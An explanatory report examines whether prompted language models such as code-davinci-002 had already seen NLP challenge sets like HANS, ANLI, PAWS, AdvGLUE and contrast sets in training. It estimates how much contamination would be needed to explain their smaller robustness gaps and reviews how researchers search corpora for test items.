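# Have prompted language models already seen the challenge sets used to test their robustness?

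## What are challenge sets, and what does it mean for a model to have seen one?

In natural language processing, a challenge set is a test set that researchers build so that a model relying on a known shortcut will fail it. Ordinary test sets are poor at catching shortcuts because they are usually collected together with the training examples, so a simple rule that works on one tends to work on the other. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups published challenge sets for language models, and the models then in use, chiefly BERT and RoBERTa, were much less accurate on them than on ordinary test sets. Later and much larger models of the GPT-3 family often lose less accuracy. The robustness gap is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set minus its accuracy on the challenge set. A small gap suggests that the model does not depend much on the shortcut.

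Another explanation is that the larger models learned from later and larger collections of web text, gathered when the challenge sets were already on the web. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of evaluation material in a model's training data. Saying that a model has "seen" a text means only that the text was in the data its developers used to set its weights. Whether this could help the model on a test item depends on which parts of the item were in the data, which depends on how people made the set.

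### The task, and two ways of getting a model to do it

Two of the main challenge sets, HANS and ANLI, test natural language inference. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and has to label the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, or "neutral" if it leaves the matter open. The usual training data is MNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Crowdworkers were given a sentence from an existing text as the premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. For example, the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" is paired with the hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third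 transmission from American 11" and labeled "entailment".

Every word of that hypothesis except "got" also occurs in the premise. A model could get the right label from the meaning of the sentences or from a rule that heavy word overlap means entailment. The rule is invalid, but it usually works on MNLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples that fit the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words, and only 261 that break it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could label them correctly with a second simple rule.

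A pretrained language model has learned to predict words from a large body of text, and one way to get inference labels from it is fine-tuning. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. The model takes the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence with a separator between them. It computes a vector C of length H for the first position in the sequence, and a new matrix W, with one row for each of the K labels, turns C into label probabilities: p = softmax(CWᵀ). Training on labelled examples then adjusts W and all the pretrained weights to raise the probability of the correct label. For the larger BERT, H is 1,024, so a three-label task adds 3,072 weights to a model that already has 340 million. Fine-tuned baselines in robustness comparisons are nearly always models of this kind.

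The alternative is prompting, in which the user writes an instruction, or some solved examples followed by an unsolved one, into the model's input, and the model continues the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this at scale in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 has room for 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so anything the model uses to answer a test item that isn't in its input comes from earlier training.

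*Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compares BERT and RoBERTa baselines with a prompted model, code-davinci-002, a successor to the original GPT-3. For HANS, PAWS and AdvGLUE, the prompts contained 16 examples drawn at random from the ordinary training data that the baselines used. They contained no challenge items, so any unfair advantage the prompted model had from exposure to those items came from before the study.

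### How researchers made the sets

HANS, built by McCoy and colleagues, tests whether models rely on the overlap rule or two narrower versions of it. The lexical overlap heuristic is the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, which is wrong for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The subsequence heuristic covers only hypotheses that are an unbroken run of words from the premise, and is wrong for "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors". The constituent heuristic covers only complete phrases in the premise's parse tree, and is wrong for "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept". For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs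 from each template, for a total of 30,000. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar grammar could not explain a model's errors.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for its sentences. Random guessing would score about 50%. A model that always answers "entailment" also scores 50%, getting every entailment example right and every non-entailment example wrong, so McCoy and colleagues report results for the two halves separately.

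*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, whose items were written by crowdworkers rather than generated from templates. Each worker received a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis, trying to make a model (BERT in round 1, RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3) get the label wrong. If the model got it right, the worker tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten in the later rounds. Other workers checked the items the model had mislabelled, and only those that passed could enter the development and test sets. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model and started over. The three test sets hold 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items with balanced labels, so chance accuracy is 33%. ANLI also has 162,865 labelled training items, a number that matters for one of the kinds of exposure described below.

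Contrast sets are edited versions of existing test items. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, mostly the original datasets' creators, make small edits by hand that usually change the correct answer. One item, from a dataset about the order of events, reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. They covered ten datasets, producing between 150 and 994 edited examples for each.

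The first contrast set that Si and colleagues report is for BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. It has only 339 examples in 70 groups, each built around one original item. Random guessing would get about half of the examples right. Gardner and colleagues also score consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every example right, including the original. With about six examples to a group, random guessing would get a whole group right roughly 2% of the time. People do not find the edits especially hard. When Gardner and colleagues tested one another on four of the ten datasets, their scores were between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals.

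Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, a set of 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". They made the pairs by swapping words in sentences from Quora and Wikipedia and by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back. The model has to classify each pair as paraphrases or not, on 677 evaluation pairs from Quora or 8,000 test pairs from Wikipedia. Random guessing would score 50%, but always answering "no" would score about 69% on the Quora part, where most pairs are not paraphrases.

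*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, which applies typos, synonym swaps, paraphrases and distracting additions to development items from five tasks in the GLUE benchmark. It keeps automatic alterations only if they mislead BERT and RoBERTa models and human annotators still agree on the original label. It also adds some human-written items, including ones from ANLI. The test set has 4,978 items, and chance accuracy is 50% on the four tasks with two labels and 33% on the MNLI portion.

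### Four kinds of exposure

One item from round 2 of ANLI uses a Wikipedia passage about melee weapons, which people use in hand-to-hand fighting, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The correct label is contradiction, but the model the writer was trying to fool answered entailment. The item comes from the development set, but it can serve as an example of a test item.

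A model has source-text exposure to the melee item if its training data contained the passage but not the hypothesis or the label. It has input exposure if the data contained the passage and the hypothesis without the label, and labelled exposure if the data also contained the label, "contradiction". Of these three, only labelled exposure would let a model reproduce the answer from memory. A model has task exposure if its training data lacked the melee item but included labelled items from ANLI's training split, from which it could learn what the labels mean and what sort of trick ANLI writers favour. Fine-tuned baselines have task exposure to MNLI by design, whereas prompted models are supposed to have none beyond the examples in their input.

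A model can see labelled items even if its training corpus doesn't include the dataset itself. Nie and colleagues print the melee item in their paper, with its label and the writer's explanation of why the model got it wrong, so any training corpus that includes the paper includes all of that. This hardly matters for a handful of items, but dataset files can expose many more. MNLI comes as tab-separated text and as JSON Lines, with premise, hypothesis and label in the same record, so a crawler that collects either file as text also collects the labels.

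The four kinds do not fit every set well. HANS has no source text, since its sentences come from templates and a short vocabulary list. For contrast sets and AdvGLUE, the source is itself a labelled item from an older dataset. A model that had memorised the original item and its label would tend to be right on AdvGLUE, where alterations must preserve the label, but wrong on a contrast set, where edits usually change it. Exposure to the older dataset could therefore shrink the gap on AdvGLUE and widen it on a contrast set.

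### Which came first, the sets or the training data?

A common defence of the fine-tuned baselines is that they never saw the challenge sets, because they were trained before the sets existed. The dates mostly support this. *RoBERTa* (2019) lists five training corpora with over 160GB of text, including all the text used to train BERT. For code-davinci-002, an OpenAI help article, which survives in a copy on the dataset site Hugging Face, gives June 2021 as the end of the training data. The table below dates each dataset by the month its paper first appeared. The files may have gone online somewhat earlier or later. For example, Zhang and colleagues wrote that PAWS "will be released".

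| Date | Dataset or training data | Place of release, or contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | MNLI (ordinary set) | Project page, tab-separated text and JSON Lines; test items on Kaggle without labels | Williams and colleagues |
| Before October 2018 | BERT's data | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia | Devlin and colleagues |
| February 2019 | HANS | GitHub repository with data and code | McCoy and colleagues |
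| April 2019 | PAWS | Google dataset page | Zhang and colleagues |
| Before July 2019 | RoBERTa's data | BERT's data, news crawled from September 2016 to February 2019, OpenWebText, Stories | *RoBERTa* |
| October 2019 | ANLI | GitHub repository | Nie and colleagues |
| 2016 to 2019 (web crawl) | GPT-3's data | Common Crawl, with WebText2, two book corpora and English Wikipedia | Brown and colleagues |
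| April 2020 | Contrast sets | Page on the AllenNLP website | Gardner and colleagues |
| Up to June 2021 | code-davinci-002's data | Composition undisclosed | OpenAI |
| November 2021 | AdvGLUE | Project website; development set public, test set on a scoring server | Wang and colleagues |

Whether a crawler could pick up a challenge set from GitHub depends partly on the file format. A text crawler can read a plain text file directly, but it can't read the contents of a compressed archive unless somebody unpacks it and posts them elsewhere.

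BERT had not seen the challenge sets' hypotheses or labels before it was tested on them. Its paper appeared in October 2018, four months before HANS, the earliest of the sets, and fine-tuning on MNLI adds no challenge items. RoBERTa's data likewise predate ANLI, the contrast sets and AdvGLUE. The dates alone do not rule out that RoBERTa saw HANS or PAWS, because both were out when its paper appeared in July 2019, and its news crawl ends in the month HANS was published. But a corpus of news articles is unlikely to contain HANS's template sentences about doctors and actors, and RoBERTa's other corpora are not obvious places for them either.

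The defence fails for source text. Rounds 1 and 2 of ANLI take all their passages from Wikipedia, by way of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset from 2018, and so do 200 of the 1,200 test items in round 3. That makes 2,200 of 3,200 test items, or 69%. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on the running text of English Wikipedia, leaving out only lists, tables and headers. They do not date their copy, and articles change, so the match is inferred and some passages will differ in wording. But BERT's training text very probably included most of the passages, and RoBERTa was trained on that text too. GPT-3 was also trained on Wikipedia, going through it about 3.4 times. Both sides of the comparison have therefore been exposed to source text from Wikipedia, so any advantage peculiar to the prompted models has to come from hypotheses, labels or labelled training examples.

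HANS and PAWS were released during the years covered by GPT-3's web crawl, but the contrast sets were not. ANLI appeared in October 2019, so only the last crawls of that year could have included it. Brown and colleagues tried to remove overlaps with the test sets they planned to use, including ANLI, but a bug made their filter miss some, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

Unlike BERT, code-davinci-002, the model in the comparison by Si and colleagues, is recent enough to have seen all of these challenge sets in training. HANS, PAWS, ANLI and the contrast sets had all been public for more than a year by June 2021. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data directly. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) lists the training data of the model's predecessor, code-davinci-001, as unknown, and notes that this made leakage from test sets impossible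 to prevent. OpenAI describes the Codex line, to which code-davinci-002 belongs, as descended from GPT-3 and trained partly on natural language. Codex models are also built to write code, and HANS and ANLI are on GitHub, the obvious place to collect it. None of this shows that the challenge sets were in the training data.

AdvGLUE is the exception, since it appeared five months after OpenAI's stated cut-off for code-davinci-002. If that date is right, the altered items cannot have been in the model's training data. However, the training data could have included the GLUE items they were made from and the 193 test items that Wang and colleagues took from ANLI.

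## Which results say that prompting is more robust, and how much contamination would explain them?

The most direct evidence that prompted models are more robust comes from Si and colleagues, who compared code-davinci-002 with fine-tuned models on HANS, PAWS, AdvGLUE and three contrast sets. They expected prompting to be more robust because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them to suit one training set. In the table below, QQP is Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, and the AdvGLUE row is an average over five tasks. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

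| Ordinary set and challenge set | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, challenge | RoBERTa, gap | code-davinci-002, ordinary | code-davinci-002, challenge | code-davinci-002, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 |
| QQP and PAWS | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| BoolQ and its contrast set | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 |
| GLUE and AdvGLUE | 91.7 | 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 14.9 |

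The prompted model has the smaller gap in every row. BERT's gaps are slightly larger than RoBERTa's, at 14.8 points on HANS and 51.2 on PAWS.

Si and colleagues did not check for contamination. They also left the cause of the small gaps open, listing the use of prompts, the training data, the training objective and the model's architecture as possible causes.

### Does the prompted model do well on the challenge sets?

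A model can have a small gap because it does well on the challenge set or because it does poorly on the ordinary one. Prompted code-davinci-002 has a smaller gap than RoBERTa on HANS only because it is 11.5 points less accurate on MNLI, the ordinary set. On HANS itself, RoBERTa is more accurate, at 77.1% compared with 75.3%.

The average for HANS also combines very different scores. On the half of the set where the heuristics give the right answer, code-davinci-002 scored between 84.0% and 87.9%, depending on the heuristic. On the half where they give the wrong answer, it scored 96.9% for lexical overlap, 53.7% for subsequence and 42.2% for constituent, which is below the 50% expected by chance. It apparently doesn't rely on the lexical overlap heuristic, but it still relies on the other two. Si and colleagues think these biases most likely come from pretraining, though they did not test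 this.

Prompting has its largest advantage on PAWS, where code-davinci-002's accuracy is 34.2 points higher than RoBERTa's, but this comparison makes the prompted model look better than it is. RoBERTa's 39.5% is below the 50% that random guessing would get, because a model trained on QQP tends to call any two questions with the same words duplicates. If Si and colleagues used the Quora part of PAWS, as the pairing with QQP suggests, always answering "no" would score 69%, less than 5 points below code-davinci-002.

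The result also depends on the prompt. With 4 examples instead of 16, code-davinci-002 rose to 80.5% on PAWS and fell to 78.2% on QQP, a gap of −2.3 points. A greater tendency to answer "no" could produce the same pattern, since "no" is correct more often on PAWS than on QQP.

Si and colleagues ran two older OpenAI models on the same pair of datasets, with 16 examples each. The larger, text-davinci-001, has 175 billion parameters and scored 72.4% on QQP and 42.4% on PAWS, a gap of 30.0 points. Prompting alone evidently doesn't make a model robust, and something in how OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 must account for much of the difference between it and text-davinci-001. That could be contamination, but it could equally be more or better training. The smaller model, text-curie-001, had a gap of only 8.0 points, narrower than code-davinci-002's, but this means little because its accuracy was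 so low even on the ordinary set (40.1% on QQP, against 32.1% on PAWS).

On AdvGLUE, the prompted model's advantage varies by task. It scored 78.4% on the altered sentiment items, against RoBERTa's 58.5%, and did slightly better on the altered items of RTE, a small inference dataset, than on the originals (87.7% against 83.4%). On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it fell from 79.8% on the originals to 57.4% on the altered items, below the 63.8% of ALBERT, another fine-tuned relative of BERT. RoBERTa is the weakest of the three fine-tuned models that Si and colleagues tested here. The prompted model's average lead is 17.6 points over RoBERTa but 7.2 over DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, which averaged 62.1%. AdvGLUE included automatic alterations only if they fooled BERT and RoBERTa models, which puts such baselines at a disadvantage regardless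 of what was in the prompted model's training data.

The contrast sets give the cleanest result, because the prompted and fine-tuned models start from similar accuracy on two of the three original sets. On BoolQ, they differ by 0.6 points before the edits and 8.9 after. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, code-davinci-002 went from 94.1% to 93.6%, while BERT went from 93.8% to 84.2%. On the third set, a reading comprehension dataset called Quoref, the prompted model's F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 86.1 to 77.0, while that of XLNet, a fine-tuned model from 2019, fell from 70.5 to 55.4. Sampling error is a concern for BoolQ because, with 339 examples, each accuracy has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, and probably more, since the examples come in groups built on the same passage.

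Si and colleagues also tested reading comprehension on unfamiliar kinds of text, using datasets that were not designed to trick models. The prompted model averaged an F1 of 77.2 on six new datasets, whether the solved examples in its prompt came from those datasets or from the familiar ones. Si and colleagues suggest that the examples mainly show the model what the task is. If so, most of what the model uses to answer comes from its earlier training, which is where any contamination would be.

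### What other comparisons found

In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) used HANS to test a 530-billion-parameter model built by Microsoft and NVIDIA. It scored 51.6% with no examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several. The much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50% however many examples it got.

The last of these scores is close to the 75.3% of code-davinci-002, but the prompts were different. Si and colleagues took their examples from MNLI, while Smith and colleagues took theirs from HANS's own training set, which contains another 30,000 pairs from the same templates as the test set. Smith and colleagues excluded examples built on the same template as the test item, but their prompts still included labelled HANS pairs, which a baseline fine-tuned on MNLI alone does not have to help it. They report neither a fine-tuned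 baseline for HANS nor an MNLI score, so a robustness gap can't be calculated from their results.

The 51.6% might suggest that the model had not memorised HANS, since a model that could recall the labels should not need examples to do it. If it got every pair it recalled right and guessed on the rest, a score of 51.6% would mean that it recalled about 3% of the pairs.

But Smith and colleagues found that without examples the model put an average of only 70% of its probability on "True" and "False", the two words it was supposed to choose between. It also strongly favoured one of the two answers, and a model that nearly always gives one answer scores about 50% on HANS whatever it has learned. The labels in HANS are "entailment" and "non-entailment", so a true-or-false question might also fail to bring out a label that the model had stored in that form. The score is evidence that the model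 did not produce memorised labels in reply to that prompt, but not that HANS was absent from the training data.

HANS could well have been in the training data, which included code from GitHub and two Common Crawl snapshots from around the end of 2020, nearly two years after HANS's release. Smith and colleagues removed each run of words that matched their evaluation tasks, along with 200 characters on either side, but they do not say whether they searched for HANS.

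The improvement with examples is also inconclusive. When Smith and colleagues allowed examples from the same template as the test item, accuracy rose substantially as they added more. When they excluded such examples, only the largest and best-trained versions of the model improved with more than a few. They conclude that prompting does not automatically prevent a model from overfitting to a narrow set of examples, the fault usually attributed to fine-tuning. The final version still made the errors HANS was built to detect. With 32 examples, and after correcting for its bias toward one answer, it scored only 26% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary".

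On round 2 of ANLI, where chance is 33%, the same model scored 36.6% with no examples and 39.6% with several. GPT-3 scored between 33.9% and 35.4%. InfoBERT, a supervised model, scored 51.4%, even though ANLI was built to defeat models of its kind. If the prompted models had seen any of ANLI, it did not help them much.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, altered existing test items with a rule-based toolkit called TextFlint. Their main model was text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, and the results were mixed. On MNLI, with three examples in the prompt, it lost 31 points when the toolkit added a sentence to the input, whereas RoBERTa lost 20. It lost less than RoBERTa when the toolkit changed numbers in the text (25 points against 35) or swapped words for their antonyms (16 against 23). On SNLI, an older inference dataset, the prompted model lost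 49 points on the antonym swaps, while two fine-tuned BERT models improved slightly.

Some of the apparent robustness in these tests may come from label imbalance. Chen and colleagues point out that antonym swaps can change a set of items from all having one label to all having the opposite label, so a model biased towards the second label looks robust. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, fine-tuned BERT scored 0% on both the number changes and the antonym swaps. Prompted with three examples, text-davinci-003 scored 98% and 69% respectively, and its accuracy was higher after each alteration than before it. Better understanding may partly explain this, but a tendency to answer "not a paraphrase" would have the same effect. Chen and colleagues describe no contamination check in their set-up.

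Much of prompting's advantage in Si and colleagues' comparison disappears against stronger fine-tuned models. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and reported the best challenge-set score among those with at least 85% accuracy on the ordinary set. The best score on the BoolQ contrast set was 79.3, almost equal to code-davinci-002's 80.0. On the IMDB contrast set it was 95.7, higher than the prompted model's 93.6. Picking the best of many models after seeing their challenge scores favors fine-tuning, but the results do show that fine-tuned models can reach these scores.

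Gupta and colleagues report best fine-tuned scores on HANS of 98.9% for lexical overlap, 70.3% for subsequence and 71.2% for constituent. Averaging the two halves of Si and colleagues' breakdown gives code-davinci-002 about 92%, 69% and 65%, so the best fine-tuned model is ahead on every heuristic. Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but that can't be right if the other figures are, because each heuristic has 10,000 pairs and the three best scores average only 80%. PAWS is still the exception, as the best fine-tuned model reached 50.9% on the Quora part, far below code-davinci-002.

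The prompted model in the same study, Mistral-7B, scored below 70% on the ordinary inference sets and failed on most of the inference challenge sets. Gupta and colleagues cite Mistral's release information, according to which the model's instruction data did not include the standard collections of NLP training sets. That is some evidence against task exposure, but challenge items could still have been in the web text used for pretraining.

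All of these studies date from 2022 and 2023, and their results may not carry over to current models.

### How contamination changes the gap

Suppose that a model saw a share c of a test set's items during training. Let s be its accuracy on the seen items and u its accuracy on the unseen ones. Its observed accuracy A is then

A = (1 − c)u + cs.

If the seen items are no easier or harder than the rest, u is the accuracy the model would have had on the whole set without exposure. Contamination has then inflated the model's score by A − u = c(s − u). The inflation is large when the model saw many items and would otherwise have got many of them wrong.

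Contamination can inflate accuracy on both of the sets that a robustness gap compares. Write 1 for the ordinary set and 2 for the challenge set. The observed gap differs from the true gap by

c₁(s₁ − u₁) − c₂(s₂ − u₂),

which is the inflation on the ordinary set minus the inflation on the challenge set. If a model saw only challenge items, the second term makes its gap look too small. If it saw only ordinary items, its gap looks too large.

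Contamination can also make a model look less robust than it is, if the model has seen the standard test set but not the challenge set. People often overlook this possibility. Suppose code-davinci-002 had seen 20% of the MNLI test items with their labels, answered all of those correctly, and seen nothing from HANS. Its accuracy on MNLI without exposure would be 72.0%, since 0.8 × 72.0 + 20 = 77.6, and its true gap would be −3.3 points instead of 2.3. This is a realistic worry because MNLI had been on the web for almost two years when HANS appeared.

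A model might also have seen the same share of both sets. If it answers every seen item correctly, the formula simplifies to

observed gap = (1 − c) × true gap.

If a model has seen the same share of the ordinary set and the challenge set, the gap between its scores shrinks, but a large reduction takes a lot of contamination. To reduce RoBERTa's 12.0-point gap on HANS to the 2.3 points observed for code-davinci-002, code-davinci-002 would have to have seen 81% of both sets. That is impossible if it answers every seen item correctly, because it would then score at least 81% on HANS, and it scored only 75.3%. The same is true of PAWS, where it would have to have seen 80% of both sets but scored 73.7%. For contamination to explain the whole difference between the two models' gaps on either HANS or PAWS, code-davinci-002 must have seen a larger share of the challenge set than of the ordinary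 set.

### How much of each set would the model have to have seen?

The formula also gives the share of a challenge set that would erase an advantage. Let t be the accuracy to which the prompted model would have to fall. Setting u = t and solving for c gives

c = (A − t) / (s − t).

For PAWS, AdvGLUE and the BoolQ contrast set, t is RoBERTa's accuracy. If the prompted model answered every seen PAWS item correctly, the share of items seen would be (73.7 − 39.5) / (100 − 39.5), or about 57%. On HANS the prompted model is no more accurate than RoBERTa, so t is instead the accuracy at which its gap would match RoBERTa's. Assuming MNLI was uncontaminated, that is 77.6 − 12.0 = 65.6%. The table gives the shares for three levels of accuracy on seen items.

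| Challenge set | Observed accuracy | Accuracy to fall to | Share seen, if seen items are 100% correct | If 90% correct | If 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 73.7% | 39.5% | 57% | 68% | 84% |
| AdvGLUE | 69.3% | 51.7% | 36% | 46% | 62% |
| BoolQ contrast set | 80.0% | 71.1% | 31% | 47% | 100% |
| HANS | 75.3% | 65.6% | 28% | 40% | 67% |

The share of items the model would have to have seen rises quickly as recall gets worse. If the model gets 80% of seen items right, it would have to have seen every item in the BoolQ contrast set, because its observed accuracy there is also 80.0%. The middle of the table is a better guide than the column for perfect recall, because a model that saw an item and its label once among hundreds of billions of words may well not reproduce the label.

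For contamination to explain these results, a model with perfect recall would need to have seen about 104 of the 339 BoolQ examples, 380 of the 677 Quora pairs in PAWS or 8,500 of the 30,000 pairs in HANS. Any measured overlap between a challenge set and a training corpus can be compared with these shares. A single file could supply any of them, since researchers usually publish a test set whole. Depending on whether a crawler picked up that file, c may be close to 100% or close to zero.

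The share of a challenge set that the model would need to have seen depends heavily on whether the target is RoBERTa's accuracy or its gap. Matching the gap takes 60% for PAWS, 45% for AdvGLUE and 32% for BoolQ, again assuming the model had seen none of the ordinary sets. If it had also seen 20% of MNLI, the share of HANS needed to match RoBERTa's gap would rise from 28% to 38%.

Less contamination is needed to explain the prompted model's lead over stronger baselines. Exposure to 19% of AdvGLUE would explain its lead over DeBERTa. For BoolQ, 3% would explain its lead over the best fine-tuned score that Gupta and colleagues report, if that score is an accuracy and not an F1. For PAWS, 15% would explain its lead over always answering "no".

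The calculation assumes that seeing some items does not help with the others. That is reasonable for the handwritten contrast sets but doubtful for HANS. HANS pairs from the same template differ only in vocabulary, so a model that had seen a few of them with labels might do better on all the rest. Contamination of well below 28% of the items could then be enough to explain the result.

The HANS breakdown sets an upper limit on memorisation. Code-davinci-002 scored 42.2% on the constituent pairs where the heuristic fails, so it cannot have memorised the correct label for more than 42% of them. If it had memorised 28%, its accuracy on the others would be about 19%, as expected of a model that usually follows the heuristic. These scores are therefore consistent with partial but not wholesale memorisation of HANS.

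The model is unlikely to have seen 36% of the items in AdvGLUE, which came out after the stated training cut-off. Items taken from ANLI make up only about 4% of the test set, so the remaining exposure would have to come from the GLUE items that were altered to make AdvGLUE. Those items are also in the ordinary set, so memorising them would raise both scores. If the model had memorised 36% of the originals and recognised them after alteration, its accuracy without that exposure would be about 75% on GLUE and 52% on AdvGLUE. It would no longer be more accurate than RoBERTa, but the gap between its two scores, about 23 points, would still be much smaller than RoBERTa's 40.

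## Do HANS, ANLI and contrast sets appear in pretraining data?

Contamination would have to cover between 28% and 57% of a challenge set to explain code-davinci-002's advantage, even if the model recalled every contaminated item perfectly. Several research groups have searched training corpora for test items, and for some of the sets they have measured shares that can be compared with this range. None of the corpora is known to be the one OpenAI used for code-davinci-002. A match can also be anything from a shared Wikipedia sentence to a complete item with its label.

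### How researchers search a corpus

All the searches look for exact copies of text, but they differ in how much of an item must match. One such item is ANLI's melee example, which has a Wikipedia passage and a nine-word hypothesis.

OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for n-gram overlap, meaning runs of n consecutive words that also appear in a test item. The researchers first put all the text in lower case and removed punctuation. They set n to the 5th percentile of item length in each dataset, with a minimum of 8 for ordinary language tasks and a maximum of 13. For ANLI, n was 13, so an item counted as "dirty" if any 13-word run in it also appeared in the training data.

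Because one shared run is enough to flag an item, this check misses few verbatim copies of long texts, but it also flags many items whose question or hypothesis the model never saw. The melee hypothesis is shorter than 13 words, so a match would almost certainly come from the passage. OpenAI saw this pattern in three reading comprehension datasets, QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, where the check flagged more than 90% of the items. In every overlap the researchers inspected, the training data contained the source passage but not the question and answer, which this report calls source-text exposure. Exposure was more serious for the Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Of the 273 schemas, 132 were in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format from the one OpenAI used for testing.

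A graded measure avoids treating one shared phrase like a full copy. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) scored each item by the percentage of its tokens that belong to an 8-token run found in the training data. A 100-token item with a single matching run of eight would score 8%. The researcher then chooses a threshold above which an item counts as contaminated. A single matching run is enough if the threshold is zero, while a high threshold requires most of the item to match. The score does not separate matches in the passage from matches in the hypothesis, so a corpus that contained only the Wikipedia passage would still give the melee item a high score, because the passage makes up most of the item's text.

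Whole-field matching does better on this point. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted an item as contaminated only if all of its input fields occurred in full in the same document, in any order. For the melee item, one document would have to contain both the passage and the hypothesis, which would be good evidence of input exposure. They did not try to match labels, because these are written in different ways. RTE labels, for example, may appear as "entailment" and "not-entailment" or as 0 and 1. They describe their figures as an upper bound on exact-match contamination, since two fields can occur in one document by coincidence. Total contamination could be higher, because a small change of wording anywhere in a copied passage would prevent a match.

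Searching terabytes of text for thousands of items requires an index. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe two indexing systems in *Infini-gram Mini*. The older one, infini-gram, treats the corpus as one long string and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, so the system can find and count them without reading the corpus. However, the list takes up about six times as much space as the text. Infini-gram mini keeps only every 32nd entry of the list and works out the others from a compressed, rearranged copy of the text. Its index is 44% of the size of the corpus, which allowed Xu and colleagues to index 46 terabytes of text.

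An index of this kind can also return the documents around a match, so researchers can check whether an item appeared with its label. Xu and colleagues took the 50-character stretch starting at each word of every item in 24 benchmarks, and called an item dirty if at least 80% of its stretches occurred in the corpus. A language model then sorted the documents containing dirty items. In DCLM-baseline, a large collection of filtered web text, 82.6% of dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. The 24 benchmarks did not include HANS, ANLI, PAWS or the contrast sets, and no comparable count of labels exists for them.

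These methods detect task exposure only if somebody searches for the training split, and researchers seldom do. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero et al., 2024) compiles 566 reports on 91 datasets from 23 contributors. Of the 432 reports that found contamination, 317 concern test sets, 95 development sets and only 20 training sets.

### ANLI

Three groups have searched for ANLI in three different training corpora. The latest search, in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), is the most informative because it treats passages and hypotheses separately. They used infini-gram to search OLMo 2's public pretraining data. From each passage and each hypothesis, they took two evenly spaced 13-grams, plus the whole text if it had no more than 50 words. They counted a text as found if the corpus contained either 13-gram, or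 if it contained the whole text and that text had at least 13 words. They ignored shorter texts because a sentence like "The man is asleep" appears in any large corpus.

The table sets their results beside OpenAI's for GPT-3.

| ANLI test set | Items sharing a 13-gram with GPT-3's data | Passages found in OLMo 2's data | Hypotheses of 13 words or more found in OLMo 2's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 72% | 10 of 273 (4%) |
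| Round 2 | 177 of 1,000 (18%) | 71% | 5 of 218 (2%) |
| Round 3 | 196 of 1,200 (16%) | 34% | 3 of 228 (1%) |

The OLMo 2 data contain most of the passages from ANLI's first two rounds, as expected, since those passages come from Wikipedia. The share falls to 34% in round 3, where only 200 of the 1,200 test items use Wikipedia. That is still about 408 items, so at least 200 of the passages found come from other public sources.

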